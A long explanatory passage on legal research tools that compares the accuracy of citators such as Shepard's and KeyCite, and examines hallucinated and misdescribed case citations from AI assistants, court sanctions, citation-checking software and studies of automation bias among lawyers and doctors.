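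A citator can't mark a case correctly if it misses later citations to that case. Judges often cite a new decision before it has a volume and page number. In 2015, district courts cited *Curvin v. Colvin*, an appeals court decision on disability benefits, at least eight times before it had those numbers. *The Complex Relationship between Citations and Citators* reports that Westlaw, LexisNexis and Bloomberg Law linked such early citations to the final version, while Google Scholar, Fastcase and Casemaker did not. Lawyers who used the free or cheaper services therefore had to search for those early citations themselves.

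### How often the labels were wrong

Kirschenfeld asked whether a citator describes cases more accurately when its editors choose from a fixed list of defined terms, which librarians call a controlled vocabulary. Shepard's had such a list, arranged from most to least serious. KeyCite used a looser set of undefined phrases drawn from the opinions.

He started with cases that Bad Law Bot had marked as negative and KeyCite had given a yellow flag, and kept the 116 in which the criticism came from unrelated lawsuits. Shepard's gave 52 of these a red symbol, although for some it had found something in the case's own appeals that KeyCite had missed. Shepard's and KeyCite agreed on the most negative later case for only 31 of the 116, and described it in the same or nearly the same words for 14 of those.

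Kirschenfeld read the opinions for the other 17 and judged that Shepard's described 11 of them accurately and KeyCite 9. Both were wrong about two. In a separate sample of 19 cases, he found Shepard's accurate in 14. This is weak evidence for the fixed list, because the services differed by only two cases in the main test, and Kirschenfeld made the judgments himself and had to write his own definitions for KeyCite's terms. He acknowledged that he could not determine from the results which service was better.

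One of Kirschenfeld's examples shows how a mild label can hide a serious problem. KeyCite labeled *Brandenburger v. Thompson* as "disagreed with" by a later court. That court had listed *Brandenburger* among several decisions that applied a rule on lawyers' fees, and then noted that the Supreme Court had rejected the rule. A lawyer can argue against another court's disagreement, but not against the Supreme Court's rejection of a rule. In 2018, Westlaw introduced KeyCite Overruling Risk, which used AI to assess the strength of cited authority. Kirschenfeld had collected his data three years earlier, so his results do not cover it.

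Paul Hellyer, who had earlier studied the California Supreme Court's citations, published a larger test in 2018. He examined 357 pairs of cases in which at least one of three citators had marked the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. The third was Bloomberg Law's BCite. According to Kristina Niedringhaus's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, all three marked the treatment as negative in only 53 pairs, or 15 percent.

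Hellyer then read the opinions to see which citators were right. Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. The cases the citators missed completely were unpublished and may matter less to lawyers. Wrong labels were a bigger problem. The sample included four cases that the United States Supreme Court had overruled. Every citator mislabeled at least one of the four overrulings, and one mislabeled three. Hellyer concluded that a lawyer's results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using."

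A lawyer who checks a case at random doesn't necessarily have a one-in-three chance of seeing the wrong symbol, because Hellyer's sample left out the many citations that all three services treated as harmless. A case with several negative citations may also get a proper warning even if the editors mislabel one of them. But the sample also left out any negative treatment that all three services missed, so the true share of missed treatments may be higher. The STAIRS recall figures were upper limits for the same reason.

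Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, later tested language models on 239 of Hellyer's case pairs. They gave the models the paragraphs in which the later court discussed the earlier case and asked how the court had treated it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when choosing among five broad categories, answering 79.1 percent correctly. GPT-5-mini did best with the citators' finer labels, at 67.7 percent.

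The score for broad categories is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have been right for 156 of the 239 pairs, or 65 percent. Gemini also failed to recognize 9 of the 30 cases that courts had overruled or otherwise invalidated, even though the researchers had already found the relevant paragraphs for it. However, both models date from 2025 and companies have released much stronger ones since, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

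### The publishers' case and lawyers' habits

The publishers argue that a busy lawyer needs help deciding what to read, and that trained editors can provide it. LexisNexis has advertised that the lawyers who edit Shepard's notice subtleties "that algorithms simply can't." In its 2026 comparison, it took the first 1,000 cases that appeared in both services for one search on the admissibility of evidence:

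| Symbol | KeyCite | Shepard's |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Orange | not used | 0.8% |
| Yellow | 20.3% | 23.2% |
| Green (positive treatment) | not used | 24.5% |
| Blue (analysis available) | not used | 47.6% |
| None | 77.3% | 1.3% |

LexisNexis presents this as an advantage for Shepard's, because a lawyer can see at a glance that later courts have followed or discussed a case. But the study counted symbols without checking whether they were right. It also stressed that the two services gave red symbols at nearly the same rate, to 24 cases in KeyCite and 26 in Shepard's. The published percentages don't show whether these were the same cases, and Hellyer's results are a good reason to check.

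There is much less evidence about what lawyers did when they saw a flag. *A Study of Attorneys' Legal Research Practices* (Mart, Nevers and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 603 practicing lawyers in 2012 about how often they used Shepard's or KeyCite to validate cases and to find more of them. Such questions can show that lawyers ran a citator, but not whether they then opened the later cases. In 2016 Kirschenfeld knew of no study that focused on how people used citators, but he cited anecdotal evidence that lawyers mostly accepted the companies' claims about validity without question. One such claim, in KeyCite's marketing, was that lawyers could "instantly verify" whether a case was good law.

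Kirschenfeld doubted that flags were worth the money, arguing that a competent lawyer has to read a case before citing it, so a symbol that only means "read the case" adds nothing. This argument is slightly overstated, because the opinion that destroys a case's authority may be one of forty that cite it, and a flag can lead the lawyer straight to it. The legal research teacher Kent Olson had suggested a better way to use the red symbol, treating it as "go" rather than "stop".

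## AI assistants from 2022 to 2026: answers in place of lists of sources

Lawyers who used a ranked list or a warning flag still had to open the opinions to learn what the law was. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, instead produced a finished answer in fluent paragraphs, often with case citations. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Such a model can write false statements, called hallucinations, as smoothly as true ones.

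Legal publishers soon released their own assistants. In October 2023 LexisNexis opened Lexis+ AI to all its American customers and promised "hallucination-free" linked citations (LawNext, 2023). Lawyers seem to have taken up AI much faster than they took up LEXIS. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey from that summer in which 96 percent of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, used AI on the job, up from 80 percent the year before. Summer associates are young and many work for large firms, so the figure is weak evidence about solo lawyers in small towns.

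### From a question to an answer with citations

Most legal AI assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Suppose the injured warehouse worker's lawyer asks an assistant whether a release is enforceable if the client signed it because her manager had threatened to fire her husband.

The system turns the question into one or more searches. It may match words, as LEXIS did in 1973, but it usually compares meanings too. For this, the designers cut every opinion into passages and use a model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and measures how close each passage comes to it. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple labels, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let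 the first stand for threats and the second for giving up a claim:

- the lawyer's question: (0.8, 0.6)
- the passage about the brewery foreman in opinion C: (0.6, 0.8)
- a passage on the formalities of signing a release: (0, 1)

The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

question and opinion C = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

question and formalities = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

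Opinion C comes first, although the judge never wrote "release" or "duress". A plain word search missed the opinion, and the ranked search found it only because a West classifier had given it the right key number.

Next, the system passes the closest passages to the language model with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model writes the answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the question, the passages and the words already on the page. It also depends on the model's training, so a sentence may reflect something common in old legal writing that none of the passages contains. Last come the citations. Either the model writes them as it goes, or a second program matches the finished sentences to passages and adds links. Each step can introduce its own kind of error:

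| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Turns the lawyer's question into searches | The question assumes something false and the answer goes along with it |
| Retrieval | Fetches the closest passages | The binding case is missing, or an overruled one is near the top |
| Drafting | Writes an answer from the passages | The answer overstates a holding or adds a rule that no passage contains |
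| Citation | Attaches a source to each statement | The link leads to a real case that doesn't support the statement |

Newer systems may repeat these steps many times. They read the results of a first search, search again and check a citator before they answer. This can help them recover from a bad start, but an early misreading can also carry through to the answer.

### A case that did not exist

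In early 2023, ChatGPT could not look up case law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline after a serving cart struck his knee on a flight, and one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT. Six of the opinions the brief cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca stood by the research.

On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they also had to write to every judge the brief had falsely credited with an opinion. Castel penalized them for bad faith, including misleading statements to the court, not for using ChatGPT. Other judges now quote his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

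Fabricated citations are references to sources that do not exist. They are embarrassing but easy to catch, since anyone who looks up the volume and page will find a different case or nothing.

### A case that did not say it

In January 2026, Richard Rollo, a lawyer in Wilmington, Delaware, signed a brief that cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002. The brief cited it to show that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have financial interests aligned with the company's. In *Leiske v. Kidd* (Will, 2026), the judge found no such idea in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate money for personal benefit. This is an unsupported citation, meaning that the source is real but does not say what the lawyer claims.

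The other side reported this brief's errors five days after Rollo filed it. A day later, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In his next letter, he insisted that the authorities "are real". The cases did exist, so any program that checks only whether a case exists would have passed *Perconti*.

Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the AI search tool he used. He had given the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without reading the authorities himself. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

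A third kind of error turned up in a test of legal AI tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. Asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that really had set that standard. But the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. The three examples fail different parts of verification:

| Citation | Does the case exist? | Does it say this? | Is it still good law? |
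|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, in *Mata* | No | There is nothing to read | There is nothing to check |
| *Perconti*, in *Leiske* | Yes | No | Makes no difference |
| *Casey*, in the Stanford test | Yes | Yes | No |

Looking up the citation catches the first, and a citator should catch the third. To catch the second, someone has to compare the sentence in the brief with the opinion.

Even a citation that passes all three checks may not do what the lawyer needs. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should ask whether a source justifies a statement in a particular court, on a particular date and at a particular stage of a lawsuit. An assistant that tells a Boston lawyer that a Ninth Circuit opinion is controlling has made a legal error, even if the citation is accurate.

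### How many filings, and how heavy the penalties

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

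Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the October version of the database and found that most of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves (885) rather than lawyers (587). Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

More recently, the number of cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, a pace that would bring it to about 200. He mostly credits better AI models, and told Robert that, all things considered, he doesn't think there are that many cases. His view deserves some weight because he also offers an automated citation checker, which would have more customers if the problem were growing. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds decisions he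 missed.

If more lawyers are using AI, hallucinations per AI-assisted filing have fallen faster than the raw count. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of civil complaints in four county courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5 percent in 2024 to about a third in 2026. The estimate is fragile, since changing one setting on a detector moved the share it flagged in one sample from roughly 10 percent to roughly 98 percent. But the conclusion holds if the estimate is even approximately right.

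The database can't show whether unsupported citations are falling too. An opposing lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one closely to see that the brief misdescribes it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Filevine (2026), a legal software company, says that misdescribed real cases are far more common than invented ones, but it gives no count and was launching a product to catch them.

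In Vaquill's analysis, the median penalty in American cases where a lawyer had to pay was a modest $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case whose judge called it "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume." The judge also struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, because the evidence suggested that a client had taken part. The total included a $15,500 fine, which NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) says the judge calculated with a formula for pricing fake citations and quotations.

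Other courts have also gone well beyond the median:

- The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers a total of $30,000, which ComplexDiscovery believes is the most any federal appeals court has imposed over fabricated citations.
- In a case called *Flycatcher*, a New York judge entered a default judgment, so that the client lost the lawsuit because of the lawyer's repeated false citations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.
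- The Ohio Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely on November 24, 2026, over four hallucinated cases and a long record of other misconduct, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) explains.

In 2007, Margolis looked hard for a court that had called a lawyer incompetent for poor research alone, and found none. The new penalties are harsher partly because many of these lawyers made matters worse after someone caught the error. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law in place, which the judge called a coverup. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months, and wrote that they might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed their AI use when they first corrected the brief.

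### False law in real opinions

Castel attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, which lawyers use to check whether cases are real, then loaded the full text of the order, including the invented opinion, with links from that opinion's citations to other fake cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts how, within days, both companies replaced the opinion's searchable text with an image.

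Both publishers now print a notice above any decision that discusses such citations. Lexis is adding a pink triangle with an exclamation mark, and plans to tell users whether the case, the quotation or the holding was invented. West has also created a key number, 46Hk789, for lawyers' use of artificial intelligence. It held 54 headnotes by June 2026. West created this key number within about three years of *Mata*, much faster than it created the one for lawyers' poor research.

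Judges have made the same mistakes as lawyers. In July 2025 two federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including false quotations. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT on one order and a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity on the other. A month earlier, a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order that relied on two nonexistent cases. One side's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it.

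These errors are few, but they matter more than a lawyer's because an order, unlike a brief, has legal force until someone gets it changed. Brinsa reports that a New York state senator introduced a bill on November 16, 2026, that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority in a ruling. The bill covers false descriptions of real decisions as well as invented ones.

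The formal rules of authority have not changed. An assistant's answer isn't binding, and a lawyer can't cite it as a reason to rule one way or the other. But lawyers may now believe more about the law before they read a judicial opinion. A headnote gave one editor's summary of one point, and the lawyer still had to combine it with others. An assistant picks perhaps five cases out of forty, states the rule they support together and applies it to the client's facts. It can have a great deal of what Patrick Wilson called cognitive authority, though it has no legal authority. If anonymous Wikipedia articles could affect which decisions Irish judges cited, AI answers probably can too.

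### How accurate the tools are

The first serious check on the publishers' promises was a 2024 Stanford study, in which Magesh and colleagues put about two hundred legal questions to AI research tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support its claim. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions.

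LexisNexis had promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. It arguably keeps that promise even when it links to a real case that doesn't support the sentence, but few customers would have read the promise so narrowly. LexisNexis has since added data from Shepard's on how cases relate to one another to its retrieval step, according to *LexisNexis announces new capabilities for Lexis+ AI including RAG enhancements*. That is a sensible response to errors like the one about *Casey*. The error rates are now out of date because the companies have replaced the models that were tested.

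*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 questions on the European Union's data protection law and 168 on Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers split each answer into single claims and compared each one with the evidence.

With a search that matched words, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best overall. On the data protection questions, only 1.5 percent of its claims were unsupported or contradicted. But its answers were long, with about 18 claims each. If every claim had an independent 1.5 percent chance of being bad, the share of answers with at least one bad claim would be

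1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 0.24

or 24 percent. The actual figure was 20 percent, 30 answers out of 149. A lawyer reading one of those thirty would usually have found one or two bad claims among many good ones, which is a tiring thing to look for.

The search method also mattered. Replacing word matching with a search by meaning raised GPT-5's rate on these questions to 36 percent but lowered the older GPT-4's from 31 to 20 percent. So an error in the answer may start in the search, and nobody can predict the result from the model alone.

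Some of this study's figures are puzzling. The stricter measure counts only contradicted claims, so the strict rate should never exceed the broad one. But for GPT-5 with word matching on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6 percent of answers and the broad rate is 8.3 percent. The two measures may have compared the answers with different texts. Until that is clear, the comparisons between systems are safer to use than the exact rates. GPT-5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

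Practicing lawyers have found many faults in AI assistants. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a chosen set of documents. Although the tool had a small collection of relevant briefs to draw on, 66 percent of its answers had problems. That figure includes answers that missed legal nuances, so it isn't comparable with a hallucination rate.

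None of this shows whether a lawyer would have done better. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, made that comparison in October 2025. Lawyers and four AI tools, including ChatGPT, answered the same American legal research questions. The lawyers scored just under 70 percent overall, and all four tools scored in the seventies. The test did not include the largest publishers' products, and set questions leave out much of what makes research hard, such as working out what to ask. Still, lawyers' unaided answers may be no better than those of a tool with a 20 or 30 percent error rate.

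Newer tests use longer tasks. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports tests of AI agents by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which a document failed if it missed a single requirement. Hicks describes later Harvey research on AI-written briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded a point the client didn't need to give up, dropped a strong argument from an earlier filing, or relied on a decision that a court had set aside. A citation check wouldn't reveal the first two errors, because they involve no false citation.

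### What courts and bar associations require

Castel's order came less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, whereas earlier research tools had existed for decades before judges wrote opinions about them. The comparison is slightly unfair because those judges blamed lawyers for failing to use a tool, while Schwartz had misused one, which Rule 11 already covered.

The American Bar Association took the same approach in Formal Opinion 512, its July 2024 guidance on generative AI, which applied existing duties such as competence and confidentiality to the new tools. The opinion says that how much checking is enough "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task." That is reasonable, because a lawyer using AI to brainstorm doesn't need to check as much as one filing a brief, but it leaves the standard to each lawyer's judgment. The opinion is more definite about managers,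 who must set clear policies for their firms.

In June 2025, two senior English judges heard two cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the other, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that anyone who put false material before a court risked contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation. It concluded that written guidance alone was not working and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

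The problem continued after the warning. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of confirmed and suspected British cases reached 100 in October 2026, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarizes a search of that year's published judgments that found at least 25 cases with AI problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

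In another English case, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The citation apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). A policy on when lawyers may use AI won't help much if an internet search can lead them to use it without deciding to.

American courts have not settled on one rule. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a rule on certifying AI use. The Ninth Circuit required a certification for two years, but only from the firm it had just sanctioned. Florida's wording has an advantage over a rule about disclosing AI use because it also covers bad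 citations copied from old briefs, which do just as much harm.

### Programs that check citations

If reading every case takes hours, lawyers will want a program that can check a brief in minutes. The simplest kind looks up whether each cited case exists. The nonprofit Free Law Project has one that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. It would have caught *Varghese*, but Hicks, writing for the organization, says it can't tell whether a case supports the point it's cited for.

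These programs also raise false alarms. In a test reposted by Xira, a checker marked a genuine case as invalid because the brief abbreviated "United States Department of Justice" and the database spelled it out. The reviewer preferred a false alarm to a missed fake, but a lawyer who gets many false alarms may start to dismiss warnings without checking the citation.

Commercial products try to do more. LexisNexis has built a marker called Shepard's Verify into its assistant Protégé, according to Particle News. Filevine's citator works on the passage a lawyer selects, whereas older citators put one signal on the whole opinion. That should help with a case like opinion A, which a later court overruled on workplace gossip but not on threats. But when a model judges whether a passage supports a sentence, it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote the draft, and lawyers need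 to know how often that happens. Even the trained editors at Shepard's and KeyCite mislabeled many of the cases in Hellyer's sample.

Clearbrief, another company, sells a report that gives the partner who signs a brief an audit trail of its citation checks. Its chief executive told LawNext (2025) that courts were demanding "documented proof". Such a record would have helped Will, who ordered Rollo to explain who had checked what and with which tools. But lawyers could also come to produce the record instead of reading the sources they cite. Will held that the duty of inquiry can't be delegated to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

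Lawyers may also be wrong about whether a check took place. One of State Farm's outside lawyers believed her AI platform connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. It did neither, and Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings.

All this has made verification a larger job than it was for Robert Carter, who in 1946 only had to shepardize his two Louisiana cases. He had found them himself, so he knew that they existed and roughly what they said. A lawyer who starts from an AI draft doesn't know either of these things without checking.

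### The case that AI makes research more thorough

With all the earlier tools, lawyers couldn't see what they had missed. In the STAIRS study, lawyers approved searches that had missed most of the relevant documents. Nobody had guessed that people would call an accident an "unfortunate situation". A language model can recognize that the phrase refers to an accident. It could read all 40,000 documents in that collection without search terms, and a person could spend the time on the documents it picked out.

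The best evidence for this view comes from surveys of statutes, in which a lawyer answers the same question for every state. The work is slow, dull, and easy to get wrong. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested AI tools against surveys that attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled. STARA, a research system built for statutes, agreed with the attorneys 83 percent of the time. When the researchers checked the disagreements, they found that many were significant omissions by the attorneys. Correcting for these omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent, which means that the attorneys were responsible for about half of its apparent mistakes.

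The same study reported much worse results for the products that lawyers could buy. Westlaw's AI survey tool scored 58 percent and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, both below the 70 percent that an ordinary retrieval system had scored in earlier work. Some of the errors occurred because the tool never found the relevant provision. A lawyer who relied on one of these products, believing that AI had made the survey complete, would have been worse off than one who knew that the search was partial.

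An assistant also changes when lawyers feel they can stop researching. The reader of a digest could finish the entries under a key number, and the user of a ranked list could at least see that there was a second page. An answer written in paragraphs doesn't show whether more sources remain. If the system passed ten passages to the model and the binding case was in the eleventh, the answer will read just as well without that case.

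Lawyers can partly get around this. They can ask for contrary authority, put the question in several ways, or run the same question through a second service, as Mart advised for ranked searches. An assistant makes each step quick, so a solo lawyer can now run searches that once took a junior associate a weekend. Researchers could measure how much lawyers find by repeating Blair and Maron's experiment on case law, asking the lawyers how complete they think their research is before telling them what they missed.

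## Whether professionals check what AI tells them: evidence from law and medicine

The lawyers in the STAIRS study could not examine the documents their searches had missed. A lawyer with an AI assistant is in a somewhat better position, because the answer usually names its sources and anyone can open them. But people don't always check them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

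Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, so Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, describes measuring both how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Courts that tell lawyers to review AI drafts rely on them to catch the errors. Williams found that studies of legal AI had measured how often the tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to notice a failure.

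### Law students with and without AI

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) report the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 law students each completed four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without AI. The researchers told them to imagine a client who wanted to keep the bill low, and to stop once they felt comfortable giving the work to a supervising attorney. The graders didn't know who had used AI.

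| Task | Grade without AI (out of 4) | Grade with AI | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 |
| Employee handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 |

GPT-4 saved the students time on every task, but their grades improved by a statistically significant amount only on the contract task. The times include any checking the students chose to do.

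Newer tools also improved quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave students either OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem before answering, or Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources first. Productivity rose by a statistically significant 50 to 130 percent on five of six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which covered the working paper, reports that the 127 students' work improved mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism. The evidence for greater accuracy was mixed.

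The finished work contained 11 hallucinations from students using o1-preview and 3 from students using Vincent AI. The earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes the Vincent AI figure as roughly the same as for students without AI. Students missed each of these errors, but the totals don't show what share of all hallucinations they caught.

When a defendant ignores a debt collection lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court is supposed to check that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 66 law students did this check on real Los Angeles cases. Half had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on, with a link to the page.

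Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26 percent less time per requirement. They caught most of its mistakes. They also accepted a few wrong recommendations on questions that students without the assistant had answered correctly, but they gained more from its good advice than they lost from these errors. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, which suggests that they were not just clicking "agree", although these differences were not statistically significant.

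The students' task was unusually easy to check because a quoted line from the file often settled the question. A quotation from a judicial opinion rarely settles a point of law, since a later court may have overruled the decision. The students also had ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys spend about four. In a sample of 92 real requests, the court had rejected none, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Unaided professionals in a hurry may therefore be a weaker baseline than the unaided students were.

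### How often people open the sources

These trials mostly graded decisions and documents, so a student who agreed with a correct recommendation without looking at the page it cited would get the same result as one who had looked. Checking was measured more directly in studies whose participants were mostly not professionals at work.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded what users of several chatbots did with the references in the answers. ChatGPT users checked references most often, but they clicked on them only about 12 percent of the time and hovered over them to see a preview about 22 percent of the time. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

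People using Google check even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked a source cited in an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, on only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of these visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. The study was observational, and Google may show summaries for simpler questions that need less follow-up. People searching Google also often have no professional duty to read the source.

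Academics do have something like that duty, and some admit to neglecting it. In the *GhostCite* (2026) survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 77 percent said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80 percent said they had never suspected a fake one. The samples are small, but people have little reason to exaggerate such failings, so the true rates may well be higher.

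These studies include no comparable figure for lawyers preparing a filing. Companies that sell AI research assistants could get one fairly easily by logging which citations a lawyer opens before copying an answer.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested automation bias more directly, by planting errors and watching how doctors respond. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the field, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

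| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The system was simulated, and after its perfect start it failed far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate. The radiologists may also have been less careful in an experiment than they would be with patients.

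*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half saw the original recommendations, and the others saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent with the original recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

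These averages cover all six cases, so if the three flawed cases caused the whole unadjusted difference of 11.6 points, doctors did about 23 points worse on those three. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from doctors who ignored a flawed recommendation and then got a hard case wrong because they lacked good advice, not from doctors who followed bad advice.

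*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a model gave a biased response about a rare blood disease, doctors' second answers often stayed the same or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not help. These results are similarly difficult to interpret, because the answers that stayed the same may include those of doctors who were right to ignore the model. The estimate is also extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio that could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to almost 5,900. Doctors tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, so some apparently sensed that something was wrong but could not improve their own answer.

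The largest experiment in this section tested ordinary reasoning. GIPA's *The evidence underneath* summarizes this 2026 work by Shaw and Nave at the Wharton business school, in which nearly 1,400 people answered puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Participants consulted AI on more than half of the puzzles. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong.

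On those figures, an AI that is right with probability p changes average accuracy by

25p − 15(1 − p)

points. This is positive whenever p is above 0.375, so an AI that was wrong 60 percent of the time would still raise the average score slightly. People can therefore do better with AI while accepting a great many of its errors. The law students' higher grades are good news for their clients, but they are weak evidence that the students checked anything.

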